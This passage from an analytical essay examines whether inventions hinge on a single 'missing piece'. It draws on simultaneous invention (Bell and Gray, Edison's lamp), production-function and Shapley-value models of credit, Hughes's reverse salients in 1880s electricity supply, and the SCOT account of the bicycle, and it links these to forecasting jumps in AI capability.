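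This goes too far. A result of 58% is twelve points below the group with full knowledge and ten points above the group with no solution. That ten-point gap is as large as the drop they treat as no difference. With about fifty people in a group, a result in the middle is weak evidence about either difference. Their criticism of the wording is stronger, and it means a tenfold shift is probably an overestimate for real cases. Their list of four solutions also fits the earlier finding that thinking about alternatives reduces hindsight bias, although they could not tell whether the list itself or the uncertainty about the answer made the difference.

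Lunney and Johnson also ask why a judgment made before seeing the solution should count as the correct one. Perhaps people who know the solution have a better idea of how hard the problem was. This is a fair question for patent policy, but it matters less for the foresight claim, which is about what people could have said before they knew the solution.

### Two telephones on one day

The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), thinks the law is wrong to look for a lone inventor. He argues that two or more teams independently arrive at almost every significant invention at about the same time. Some of the evidence dates from 1922, when William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous invention or discovery. Lemley adds that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the technology independently.

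There are good reasons to expect such coincidences. Rivals respond to the same demand and read the same publications. A fall in battery prices, for example, may make a device feasible for all of them in the same year. And if invention proceeds in small steps, as Lemley puts it, the thirteenth step is likely to follow the twelfth, so everyone who has taken the twelfth is close to the thirteenth.

However, the numbers do not establish "almost all". A list of 148 coincidences can't show how common they are without a count of the inventions that had none. The lawsuit figure shows that copying is rare among the people whom patent holders sue, but an independent inventor may have made the same invention years later.

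Lemley's best example is the telephone. IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) reports that another legal scholar, Lea Shaver, also treats it as the archetypal case. A telephone has to turn sound into an electrical signal and back again. Hermann von Helmholtz had built an apparatus that produced vowel sounds electrically, and Alexander Graham Bell testified that knowing about it had led him to similar experiments. Philipp Reis had developed a transmitter in 1860. Lemley thinks Bell's real contribution was to vary the strength of the current to match the variations in the voice, and Thomas Edison was experimenting with that too.

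Elisha Gray put the same elements together and filed a caveat, a notice of the invention, at the Patent Office on the same day in 1876 that Bell filed his patent application. Bell did not get a telephone to work until that March, after he had filed. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, where Bell won by four votes to three in 1888. The three dissenters would have given priority to a third claimant, Daniel Drawbaugh.

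It is hard to find a consistent "last step" in these cases, because conceiving the idea, filing the papers and building a working device can each be decisive, depending on who is judging. Glidden won partly because the fence had succeeded. Bell won with an application that described a device which did not yet work. In a ruling that a reader quotes beneath Lemley's later reply to critics, the Patent Office applied another standard to Gray. It found that he had been the first to conceive and disclose the variable-resistance transmitter, but had lost any right to have it considered because he did not complete it until others had shown its usefulness.

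### When are two inventions the same?

John Howells and Ron Katznelson accuse Lemley of confusing related work with the invention itself. A patent defines an invention exactly, and two people working "along similar lines" may have invented different things. Their main example is Edison's lamp. Lemley credits William Sawyer and Albon Man with the light bulb and Edison with a better filament. Howells and Katznelson reply that the courts found Sawyer and Man's patent invalid. They add that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours, while Edison's design led to lamps that lasted a hundred times as long.

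In a rejoinder on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011), they add that interferences, the official proceedings in which rivals claim the same invention, are very rare. They also come close to stating the missing-piece story outright when they say that Lemley's policy would deny patents to people who supply "the key missing ingredient that unlocks an entire field".

In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley replies that his critics examined only four of 33 inventions, leaving out the telephone, the telegraph and the computer, and that they ignored Joseph Swan, who developed a competing lamp in England. He does not dispute that Edison and the Wright brothers made useful contributions, but he denies that they made them alone. IPBiz's *More on "myths" surrounding simultaneous independent invention* (2017) quotes Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, who defends Lemley by saying that he is making a historical claim about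 how much Edison built on others' work, not a claim about the scope of anyone's patent.

Howells and Katznelson find real errors. Lemley's draft, for instance, implied that Alexander Fleming held patent rights over penicillin, which he never patented. They are also right that a list of people working on lamps does not show that any of them had a durable one. But their evidence is narrow. Interference statistics leave out everyone who gave up after hearing of a rival, never applied, or described the same idea in different words. And when a court upholds a patent against earlier work, it establishes that the invention differed from that work, but not that the difference caused the later success. The hundredfold gain in lamp life is better evidence of that than any legal ruling.

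Lemley's history damages the heroic-inventor narrative, since someone else would probably have produced a telephone soon if Bell had not. It does much less harm to the missing-piece story. When several people independently try to make an electric current vary with the voice, that suggests there was a gap that experts could see, and Lemley himself describes the telephone as a well-known target. Simultaneous invention, where it is real, therefore supports the foresight claim.

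### Statues and brand names

Legal rules can explain why one person owns a patent, but not why schoolchildren learn that person's name. The historian Christine MacLeod's 2007 book *Heroes of Invention* traces how British inventors went from suspect characters to national heroes. In the eighteenth century, many people associated inventors with "projectors", who promoted dubious schemes to investors. In 1824, five years after James Watt died, the prime minister chaired a meeting in London to raise money for a monument, and a colossal statue of Watt later went up in Westminster Abbey.

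MacLeod shows that the credit given to Watt was partly political. Manufacturers and reformers wanted recognition for industry in a country whose monuments mostly honoured monarchs, aristocrats and soldiers, and a single great inventor served that purpose better than a list of engine builders. Even so, the inscription on the statue praises Watt for the *improvement* of the steam engine, though people came to remember him as its inventor.

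Companies had commercial reasons to promote a name. The company that came to dominate the American telephone industry carried Bell's name, and Lemley thinks Bell's reputation owes as much to success in court and in the market as to work in the laboratory. Lemley describes a more blatant case, the film projector. Francis Jenkins built one that held each picture still for a moment, which Edison's machine did not. Jenkins's financial backer stole the prototype and sold it to a theatre chain, which marketed it as the "Edison Vitascope" because Edison was already famous. Edison kept the credit even though Jenkins recovered some money.

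An inventor's fame also depends on the period in which they worked. *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D* describes a 1927 *New York Times* editorial suggesting that teams of company scientists had replaced the solitary "garret inventor". Individual inventors kept working, however. Chester Carlson invented the Xerox photocopying process and Samuel Ruben developed Duracell batteries, but neither is nearly as well known as Edison. Arguing from famous inventions therefore creates a sampling problem, because the examples that come to mind most easily are the ones that somebody had a reason to turn into a story about one person.

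## If every part is necessary, how much of the gain belongs to the last one?

The Supreme Court was able to uphold Glidden's patent without calculating how much the coiled barb added to the fence. Doing so requires a rule that links the quality of the parts to the performance of the whole, and another for dividing a joint gain among the parts.

### Two rules for a machine made of parts

Give each part a quality q between 0 (missing or useless) and 1 (perfect). Under the weakest-part rule, which economists call a Leontief production function after the economist Wassily Leontief, the whole is as good as its worst part:

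performance = the lowest of q₁, q₂, … qₙ

In that case, improving any part except the worst achieves nothing. Ten right gloves and three left gloves make three pairs, and an eleventh right glove doesn't add a fourth.

The other rule multiplies the qualities together:

performance = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The economist Michael Kremer built a model around this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. Kremer defined a worker's quality, q, as the expected share of a product's maximum value that remains after the worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a one-in-twenty chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. If quality halves in two tasks, output falls by 75%, however well everyone else works. The model also assumes that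 extra workers can't make up for lower quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

Under the product rule, any improvement helps as long as no part is at zero. How much it helps depends on how good the other parts are at the time.

### Case A: four finished parts and a gap

Suppose a machine has five parts. Four are perfect, and the fifth goes from 0 to 1. Under either rule, performance also goes from 0 to 1, so all of the gain really does come at the last step, as in the purest form of the missing-piece story.

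One way to assign credit is to remove a part from the finished machine and measure how much performance falls. Removing any of the five takes performance back to zero, so by this test each part contributed the whole gain, and their contributions add up to five times the actual gain. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use this situation in *The Shapley Value*, their teaching slides on game theory, to show that a group can't pay every member what it would lose without them.

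The Shapley value is a standard way to handle this problem. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each contributor's share is the average amount their arrival adds across all the orders. Suppose two partners could earn 1 and 2 separately but earn 4 together. If the first partner arrives first, they add 1 and the other adds 3. In the opposite order, each adds 2. Their shares are therefore 1.5 and 2.5, which sum to the 4 they earn together.

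In case A, the five parts can arrive in 120 possible orders, and the machine starts working when the last one arrives. Each part comes last in 24 of those orders, so each gets one fifth of the credit, including the part that came last in history.

Jackson and colleagues give four conditions that only this division meets. The shares must add up to the whole gain, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, and anyone who never adds anything must get nothing. If the joint project consists of two separate ones, a contributor's share must be the sum of their shares in the two. These conditions are reasonable, but they define a fair division rather than describe what happened. Some of the orders are impossible in practice, since nobody can work out how to steer an aeroplane in flight before it has wings. The method also ignores difficulty. A fuel tank that any tinsmith could make gets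 the same fifth as a control system that took years to design, provided the machine needs both.

A defender of last-step credit could reply that the last part usually comes last because it is the hardest. Kremer has a related result that when work is done in stages, the most skilled people do the final ones, because a mistake there ruins more valuable work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The comparison with invention is loose, because a bad attempt at the last component rarely destroys the designs of the other four. A part may also come last because nobody looked for it sooner.

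The product rule also suggests that case A should be fairly uncommon. The benefit of improving one part is proportional to the product of the others, so while the fifth part is at zero, improving the other four has no benefit. For case A to arise, somebody must have had another reason to finish those four. Car makers, for example, developed petrol engines without any thought of flying.

### Case B: five parts that improve in turn

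Now suppose that all five parts exist but are mediocre, with a quality of 0.5 each. Engineers perfect them one after another.

| Parts perfected | Performance, weakest-part rule | Performance, product rule | Gain from this step, product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.031 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

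Under the weakest-part rule, the first four improvements have no effect and the fifth doubles performance. Under the product rule, every improvement doubles performance, but the last supplies about 52% of the total gain and the first about 3%. The engineers who made those two improvements did equally good work, and the last gain is sixteen times as large as the first only because the other four parts were already perfect. If they had perfected the parts in the opposite order, the improvement that supplied 3% would have supplied 52%, and the one that supplied 52% would have supplied 3%. The Shapley value again gives each part a fifth of the gain.

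Whether case B contains a jump depends on the trend a researcher compares it with. If the improvements come ten years apart, the last doubling arrives exactly on schedule for an exponential trend, so the discontinuity is zero by AI Impacts' measure. The same doubling arrives about 33 years early if the trend is a straight line drawn from the first value to the fifth, and AI Impacts would label that discontinuity moderate.

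Customers can make the last step look even more dramatic. Suppose nobody will buy the machine until its performance reaches 0.6. After four improvements it stands at 0.5 and sells nothing. The fifth doubles performance to 1.0, just as each earlier improvement doubled it, but now sales start abruptly. A historian who studied the sales figures would see case A.

The threshold also determines which part looks decisive. With the same parts, the fourth improvement would have started sales if customers had accepted 0.4, and the third would have if they had accepted 0.2.

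### Stand-ins

Something else can often do the work of a poor or missing part, though both cases assume that nothing can. Firms in poor countries deal with this problem all the time. Kremer describes how McDonald's arranged its own beef production when it could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it.

In case A, suppose a person or a cruder device can do the fifth part's job with a quality of 0.7. Performance then rises from 0.7 to 1 when the real part arrives, a modest improvement to a machine people already use. In case B, suppose a stand-in of quality 0.8 does each part's job until engineers perfect that part. Under the product rule, performance then rises from 0.33 to 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and finally 1. The last step's share of the gain drops from 52% to 30%, and the machine passes the usefulness threshold of 0.6 at the third improvement instead of the fifth.

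People fill gaps of this kind when firms introduce AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps under the weakest-part rule. A firm can give each step to a person, to a person using AI, or to AI alone, so an AI system that fails at one step can still be useful. AI can also carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain, and a firm may gain by including a step that people do better. The gains therefore depend on how the steps suited to AI cluster together, and a better AI does not always bring a larger return. The paper's data fit this, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. People soften the all-or-nothing pattern but don't always remove it, because fixing one weak step between two long chains could be worth far more than fixing a step elsewhere.

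Substitutes affect credit as well as speed. In Shapley's example with gloves, a pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. If one person has a right glove and another has a left glove, each gets 50 cents. If eight people have left gloves, the person with the right glove gets 89 cents, because they complete a pair in every order of arrival except those in which they come first. Each person with a left glove gets between one and two cents, even though every pair needs a left glove.

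The same reasoning applies to rival inventors. If two people in case A could independently supply the fifth part, as Bell and Gray perhaps could with the telephone, each would add something only by arriving fifth with the rival sixth, which happens in one order out of thirty. Each inventor's share therefore falls from a fifth to a thirtieth, even though the machine needs the part as much as before and starts working just as suddenly once it has one.

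### Why people name one cause

People rarely divide credit equally, even though the arithmetic so often favours equal shares. The philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed this habit in *A System of Logic* (1843). When someone eats a particular dish and dies, people call the dish the cause of death, although the person's constitution and state of health were just as necessary. Mill argued that those other conditions were lasting states that could have gone on indefinitely without killing anyone, whereas the effect began as soon as the meal supplied the missing condition. This makes the last condition look more closely connected to the effect than the others, when it is not.

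Mill also gives the example of a law passed by a chairman's casting vote. People may say that this vote caused everything that followed from the law, but nobody believes it counted for more than any other vote in favour. They single it out because they want to hold the chairman responsible. What people call "the cause" depends on the purpose of the conversation, and Mill thought the choice had no scientific basis.

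The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found more order in these choices. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) sets out their two main principles and argues that later experiments support both. People tend to pick abnormal conditions and free, deliberate human acts as causes. After a fire, they name the short circuit or the dropped cigarette, not the oxygen in the air. But in a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, the oxygen would be the cause.

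A late component usually satisfies both principles. The older parts have become as familiar as oxygen, while the new one departs from what is normal, and somebody added it on purpose. But what counts as normal depends on the observer. A glider builder in 1903 might well have seen the petrol engine as the remarkable addition, while a car maker would have taken it for granted.

Timing also affects how people assign credit. They are more inclined to say that the last basket won a basketball game than that the first one did, although both scored the same number of points. When either of two events would have been enough, people credit the earlier one instead. This may be why a component gets credit for coming last, while rival inventors of that component argue over who was first.

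Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain the preference for abnormal conditions through the alternatives that people imagine. A norm, in their sense, covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. When something breaks a norm, people readily imagine that it hadn't, notice that the outcome would have been different, and call it the cause. Imagining a world without oxygen takes more effort. Hitchcock and Knobe also point out that nobody needs the idea of "the" cause to predict anything. To predict how the five-part machine will perform, an engineer needs to know the quality of each part and the rule that combines them, but not which part matters most.

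People show this habit even without hindsight. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* reports four experiments in which people considered outcomes that had not happened yet, and they again tended to choose the factor that broke a norm as the cause. A forecaster who names one striking absence in today's AI as the thing that will make the difference may be choosing a cause in the same way.

### Equal credit does not mean gradual progress

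Evidence like Lemley's, that many people contributed to an invention, is little help in judging whether performance jumped. Each part gets a fifth of the credit in both case A and case B, but performance in case A goes from zero to its full level in one step, while in case B it can double with each of the five parts.

How much of the gain belongs to the last part depends on the condition of the others just before it arrived. If the others were already finished, the last part accounts for the whole gain. If they were still poor, it could not have changed much by itself. If they were improving quickly, some of the later gain belongs to them.

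Performance can rise steeply even when no part comes last. Suppose all five parts improve together, from 0.5 to 0.6 and so on up to 1. Under the product rule, performance goes 0.03, 0.08, 0.17, 0.33, 0.59, 1. The final round brings the largest gain and takes the machine past the threshold of 0.6, but every part improves by the same amount in every round, so all five are equally good candidates for the missing piece.

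For the aeroplane, the useful evidence is therefore how good wings, engines and propellers were in the years before 1903, and how much they improved afterwards. The Wrights' first flights were short, which suggests that control was not the only part that still needed much improvement.

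## How do historians of large technical systems explain bottlenecks?

Everybody knew which five parts the finished imaginary machine needed, but electricity companies in the 1880s had no such list. They kept finding new kinds of customer, and serving them exposed weaknesses in parts of the business that had seemed good enough. The American historian Thomas Hughes built a general account of technical change on cases like this, above all in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany. He studied large technical systems, which are networks of devices, firms, rules and people that work only as a whole.

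### A dent in the line

The parts of a growing system improve at different speeds. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part that has fallen behind and holds back the rest. In military language, a salient is a bulge in a front line, so a reverse salient is a dent. In a 1980s interview that appears in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), Hughes says he took the image from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun. He found "bottleneck" too rigid, because a front advances and falls back unevenly. A part is a reverse salient only in relation to other parts, so nobody can identify one by examining a single part.

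To fix a lagging part of a system, engineers first restate the lag as "critical problems", narrower questions that a person or team might solve. *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) traces this idea through Hughes's work. In a 1976 article on high-voltage lines, for example, the "reverse salient", or lagging part, was the power lost between the wires as engineers raised the voltage. Three engineers, at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell, solved the problem independently. Hughes called inventions like theirs "conservative" because they repair the lagging part and let the system keep growing. If nobody can repair it, a "radical" invention may start a competing system.

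Improving some parts of a system can also cause other parts to lag. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of the ship's compass. From the middle of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones, and later added electric motors and lights. The iron and the motors disturbed the magnetic compass, which had worked well enough on wooden ships. Better guns then lengthened firing ranges, so a faulty bearing caused larger errors in aim. With funding from an arms race, Elmer Sperry and other inventors had introduced the gyrocompass by the eve of the First World War. It relies on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields. Nobody in 1840 would have said that a wooden sailing ship lacked a gyrocompass, because the need for one arose from later improvements to ships and guns.

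The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg had published a related argument in 1969. A firm would be glad to cut any of its costs, so the desire for profit doesn't explain why inventors work on one problem and not another. He argued that imbalances between connected parts direct their attention. One of his examples came from machine tools. Frederick Taylor invented a chromium-tungsten steel that greatly increased the speed of cutting tools, according to *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of Hughes's *American Genesis*. Lathes built for slower tools could not stand the strain. Under the weakest-part rule, the lathe was now the only part worth improving, and its makers had to redesign it.

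### What electricity supply lacked, 1882 to 1895

In 1882, Thomas Edison opened a central power station on Pearl Street in Manhattan that supplied direct current, which flows in one direction. *Edison Lost The War Of Currents* (Kellner, 2018) reports that the network began to lose voltage beyond about a mile. *Reverse Salients* (Campbell) quotes the writer Tom Standage, who uses this short range as a standard example of Hughes's idea.

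The range was short because a wire turns some of the power it carries into heat:

power lost = current² × resistance of the wire

The power delivered is voltage times current. At ten times the voltage, a company can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current, and the same wire wastes only a hundredth as much. But household lamps needed a low voltage. In his 1889 article *Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison gave 200 volts as the upper limit for direct-current incandescent lighting, against 1,000 to 3,000 volts for alternating current. High-voltage direct current was possible, and the engineering company ABB records a 57-kilometre line between Miesbach and Munich in 1882. The critical problem behind the complaint about distance was that nobody had a cheap way to bring the voltage down again at the far end.

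The transformer solved the problem of direct current's short range. It consists of two coils of wire on an iron core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages. It works only when the current keeps changing, so it needs alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. By 1886 engineers in Europe and the United States had transformers good enough for public lighting. In Hughes's terms, this was the radical outcome because the solution belonged to a competing system.

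Edison's company disputed that its rivals had solved anything, because in its view alternating current lacked safety. The Henry Ford's *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Company* describes an 1887 pamphlet that praised direct current and reprinted reports of horrific deaths from high-voltage alternating current.

The alternating-current system also lacked a meter and a good motor. Edison's companies billed customers with a chemical meter, in which direct current carried metal from one plate to another. This meter wouldn't work with alternating current, which would carry the metal back each time it reversed. Oliver Shallenberger, who worked for Westinghouse, found a workable principle for an alternating-current meter in the spring of 1888.

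That same spring, on 16 May 1888, Nikola Tesla presented a motor in the lecture *A New System of Alternate Current Motors and Transformers*. He told American electrical engineers that transformers had already given them "a relatively perfect system of distribution", in which comparatively little remained to be done. The important open question was whether alternating current could drive motors. Many people had tried, and Tesla listed four kinds of motor they had proposed, but as far as he knew no attempt had given the desired result. In the discussion afterwards, Elihu Thomson said that he had been working towards similar ends and had described his own motor to the same institute a year earlier. So at least two leading engineers could say what was missing, and roughly what it had to do, before anyone had a commercially successful version. An engineer whose article appears in Tesla Universe's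 *Newspaper and magazine articles related to Nikola Tesla* specified more exactly that the machine had to start by itself, turn in only one direction, and run without keeping exact step with the generator.

Tesla's motor used two alternating currents that peaked at different moments, an arrangement called polyphase. The currents magnetised coils round a ring in turn, so the magnetic poles moved round the ring and pulled the rotor after them. The motor therefore needed no commutator, the sliding switch that Tesla blamed for most of the trouble with direct-current machines.

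Early in 1888, the two camps debated the merits of their systems quite broadly. From the middle of the year, after Shallenberger and Tesla had filled these two gaps, Edison's direct-current side concentrated its public argument on safety.

The motor did not solve the problem either. William Anthony tested two samples for Tesla. One produced about half a horsepower and turned somewhat more than 50% of the electrical power into motion, and the other produced one and a quarter horsepower and converted somewhat more than 60%. Anthony thought this fair for such small machines. But polyphase motors needed new generators and extra wires, while American alternating-current stations supplied a single current, at a frequency too high for the motor. The existing network had become the lagging part. Wise (2024) reports in *The Old GE, 1886-1986* that George Westinghouse bought Tesla's patent in 1888,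 but his engineers could not turn the system into a commercial product, and he suspended the work in 1890 because he was short of money.

Two European companies, AEG and Oerlikon, had built useful motors by then. In 1891 they sent polyphase power 111 miles from Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, when most lines were less than five miles long. How large a jump this seems depends on the comparison. The Frankfurt line was more than twenty times as long as an ordinary commercial line but only about three times as long as the 1882 line to Munich, a small demonstration.

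Experts still did not agree that electricity was the best way to transmit power over long distances. In 1890 the company that planned to harness Niagara Falls held a competition for ways of transmitting the power. The suggestions included wire cables, hydraulics and compressed air, and no entry won first prize. Westinghouse, who owned Tesla's American patent, recommended compressed air. The Niagara company chose polyphase alternating current in May 1893.

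The system owed its success to sending alternating current over long distances, but when the power came on in 1895, the first customer was an aluminium maker less than a mile from the falls that needed direct current for its process. Pearl Street could have supplied power over that distance. Buffalo's street railways, 22 miles away, also needed direct current.

The rotary converter made this possible. It combined an alternating-current motor and a direct-current generator in one machine. Charles Bradley had designed it in 1887, and the first lawyer he asked thought it too obvious to patent, but the lawyer's partner applied anyway and got the patent. Eight years later the converter was an important part of the system. When Westinghouse's designer Benjamin Lamme developed better converters, he found that General Electric owned Bradley's patent, so the obstacle was now legal. David and Bunn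 (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, call the converter a "gateway technology", one that links otherwise incompatible networks, and study how it helped alternating current expand and drive out direct current.

### Laws and banks as components

Street railways had spent heavily on direct-current motors and had staff who knew how to run them. Hughes called the effect of such commitments technological momentum. A system accumulates machinery, skills and organisations that depend on it, and these keep it developing in the same direction. Shields summarises Hughes's later view as a compromise in which outside forces easily shape a young system, while an old one with high momentum does more to shape its surroundings, though it can still change course. A superior component may therefore achieve very little until something like the converter makes it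 work with the equipment people already own.

Hughes counts organisations as components of a technical system. For electricity supply, he lists turbines and high-voltage grids alongside investment banks, university engineering departments, regulators and public opinion. He calls the people who fit these components together "system builders". Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity supply, kept lowering prices to sell more power and increase gross profits. Sperry often had to set up a company to make a new device, because established manufacturers did not want to abandon products they had invested in.

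London is Hughes's best case for treating laws in the same way. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had one consolidated network with a few large stations, while Greater London had 65 electricity companies and authorities, 49 types of supply system and ten frequencies. A Londoner could use several kinds of electricity in a day. Hughes blamed a series of laws, beginning in 1882, that kept supply within local government boundaries. The engineers' institution complained at the time about "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Hughes found little wrong with British science, engineers or machines.

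Contemporaries had seen problems with the law much earlier. Hedges, in *Central-Station Electric Lighting*, a book of September 1888, blamed the 1882 Act for Britain's slow start and repeated a description of it as a "boa-constrictor". One clause of the Act let a local authority buy out a private company after 21 years, which discouraged investors. Parliament lengthened the period to 42 years in 1888. This removed part of the obstacle they complained about, but the local boundaries and London's patchwork of small networks remained.

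British voters and politicians valued local government, and local councils could not have regulated a network that spread across several districts. Councillors therefore saw protection in a law that engineers called a bottleneck, and Hughes does not mean that the law was simply a mistake.

### What is left of the missing piece

An observer asked what electricity supply lacked could reasonably have said a transformer in 1884, a motor in 1888 and perhaps more capital in 1890, but none of these completed the system. This counts against the first premise of the inductive argument, which needs a last component whose arrival can coincide with the jump. It also means that "the missing piece" describes what the system lacked at one moment. According to the blog Rough Type, lags tend to return to the same places, so a problem everyone thought solved, such as refrigeration, becomes a problem again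 as the system advances. Direct current lost out for long-distance transmission in the 1890s but is now economically advantageous for it, as Löf explains in *Introduction to HVDC Technology* (2025).

Hughes's evidence on foresight favours the missing-piece story more than its critics usually allow. Tesla and Thomson correctly identified the motor problem, and the Frankfurt demonstration came a little over three years after Tesla's lecture. Sperry made a career of finding such problems. According to Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, he would enter a new, fast-growing field, stay about five years, and leave around the time large companies assigned their own staff to its problems. He took out more than 350 patents this way, which would have been very hard if important gaps became visible only after someone had filled them.

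The inventors in these histories were good at identifying the obstacle in front of them. There is much less evidence that they could predict the next one, or how much the system would gain. Tesla was confident that his motor would "at once establish" the superiority of alternating current for transmitting power, but two years later the motor's owner temporarily gave up on it. Shields argues that removing a reverse salient speeds up a system only if the rest of it is still expanding, and that a radical solution can seriously harm the original system, as the transformer did to Edison's.

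### Who decides what is lagging?

In his interview, Hughes describes Verdun as a German bulge that the French had to push back, while Shields treats it as an obstacle to the German advance. A historian has to choose a side before identifying a reverse salient, because a dent in one army's line is a bulge in the other's. In electricity supply, the lag similarly depends on where the historian draws the system's boundary. A historian who follows direct current will identify its short range as the lag. One who starts with alternating current will identify the lack of a motor, and one who includes Parliament will identify the Electric Lighting Act of 1882.

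Which part of a system counts as a bottleneck depends on the goal as much as on where the boundary is drawn. In Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance, as Hughes reports it, Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued accuracy partly because that was what it knew how to improve. Other laboratories and manufacturers put reliability and cost first. These groups would have disagreed about which part was behind even if they agreed on every measurement. Shields reports a similar finding by Shannon Brown about the US Army's adoption of electrical equipment. Brown concluded that the apparent hindrances were administrative and reflected individual officers' choices, which made sense in a military setting.

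Hughes also used the term "reverse salient" loosely. In a 1987 essay he wrote that nuclear power had brought reverse salients that were hard to correct, but Shields points out that he never said what they were. Ann Fitzpatrick, who studied the design of thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos, found the term too broad and went back to "critical problem". Shields tries to tighten the definition of a reverse salient with four conditions: the system must be expanding, someone must have identified the obstacle, it must block an important goal, and it must be peculiar to that system.

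Under the second condition, an obstacle counts as a reverse salient only if practitioners noticed it. This makes it hard to use Hughes as evidence of foresight, because the obstacles they missed are excluded by definition. Shields also allows obstacles that were "identifiable", but a historian who knows what happened next is badly placed to judge which ones were. Künneke raises a broader doubt about theories of technical change, which rest on analysis after the event and so are not straightforward to apply to a change still under way, such as the liberalisation of electricity markets.

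Bocquet (2006), a French critic, objects that Hughes often ultimately explains events by the careers of great inventors and entrepreneurs more than by social or institutional processes. If so, the system builder has become the new hero. The objection has some force, since Hughes wrote a long biography of Sperry and called him a childhood hero. But it doesn't fit the chapters on London's laws well.

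Documents written at the time partly answer the charge that historians identify bottlenecks only in hindsight, so Tesla's lecture and Hedges's book are better evidence here than any later history. But contemporaries had their own reasons for singling out a problem. Tesla said the motor was the open question, and he had brought two motors to the lecture. The company that warned the public about high voltages sold low-voltage electricity.

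## How does one design come to be seen as the invention?

Edison's and Westinghouse's engineers disagreed about which part of electricity supply was lagging, but they were all trying to supply electricity. Sometimes people don't even agree on what a machine is for. In the 1880s, some British cyclists wanted a fast machine for sport, and others wanted one that wouldn't throw them over the handlebars. The two groups would have disagreed about what the bicycle lacked.

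The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker built their theory of the social construction of technology (SCOT) on disagreements like this one. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984), they argue that no device has a single best design waiting for somebody to complete it, and that the design people later call "the invention" is the one that various groups eventually settled on. Scholars had cited this work more than 700 times by March 2005, according to the blog post *SCOT* (2005).

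### The same kind of explanation for winners and losers

Pinch and Bijker took their main rule from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, physicists came to believe in X-rays, and some also believed in N-rays, which turned out not to exist. Under Bloor's rule, a sociologist may not explain the first belief by the evidence and the second by wishful thinking.

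For machines, the rule means that a historian can't say one design won because it worked and another lost because of prejudice or bad luck. Pinch and Bijker wrote that success "is precisely what needs to be explained". They thought historians seldom tried to explain it, and cited a count of only nine articles on failed innovations in 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture*. When historians write about so few failures, the designs that survived easily look like the only ones possible.

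Pinch and Bijker give the short example of Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic. For about ten years after Leo Baekeland published the process in 1909, hardly anyone recognised how good the material was, and the market for synthetic plastics got worse during the First World War. In 1918 suppliers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, and Bakelite became cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker say one can only speculate whether it would have become important without the cheap phenol. Many histories of plastics begin with Bakelite's excellent properties, as if those explained everything that followed, but the properties were presumably much the same in 1909 as in 1918, so they can't explain the timing. They may still explain why cheap phenol helped Bakelite and not some worse resin.

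### From the high-wheeler to the safety bicycle

In this theory, a relevant social group is a set of people who attach the same meaning to a device. Something counts as a problem only if it is a problem for some group.

The Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, had a large front wheel and a small back one. The rider pedalled the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moved the bicycle by one circumference of that wheel:

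distance per pedal turn = π × wheel diameter

One turn of the pedals moves a 40-inch wheel about 3.2 metres and a 56-inch wheel about 4.5 metres, so the bigger wheel is 40% faster at the same pedalling rate. The "young men of means and nerve" who rode Ordinaries for sport wanted speed, so makers built them larger wheels. Rudge was still making a 56-inch model in 1892.

Women and elderly men considered the high-wheeled bicycle dangerous. The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel, and usually went over the handlebars if the wheel hit a brick. Women also faced a moral objection, since tricycles were considered the acceptable choice for them. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church. To make the bicycle safer, designers lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back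 or sloped the fork.

Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups see the same device as a different thing with different problems. It affected the metal as well as people's opinions, because makers who wanted a faster Ordinary raised the front wheel and those who wanted a safer one lowered it. (There was also a group of anti-cyclists, who threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels. For them the problem was the bicycle.)

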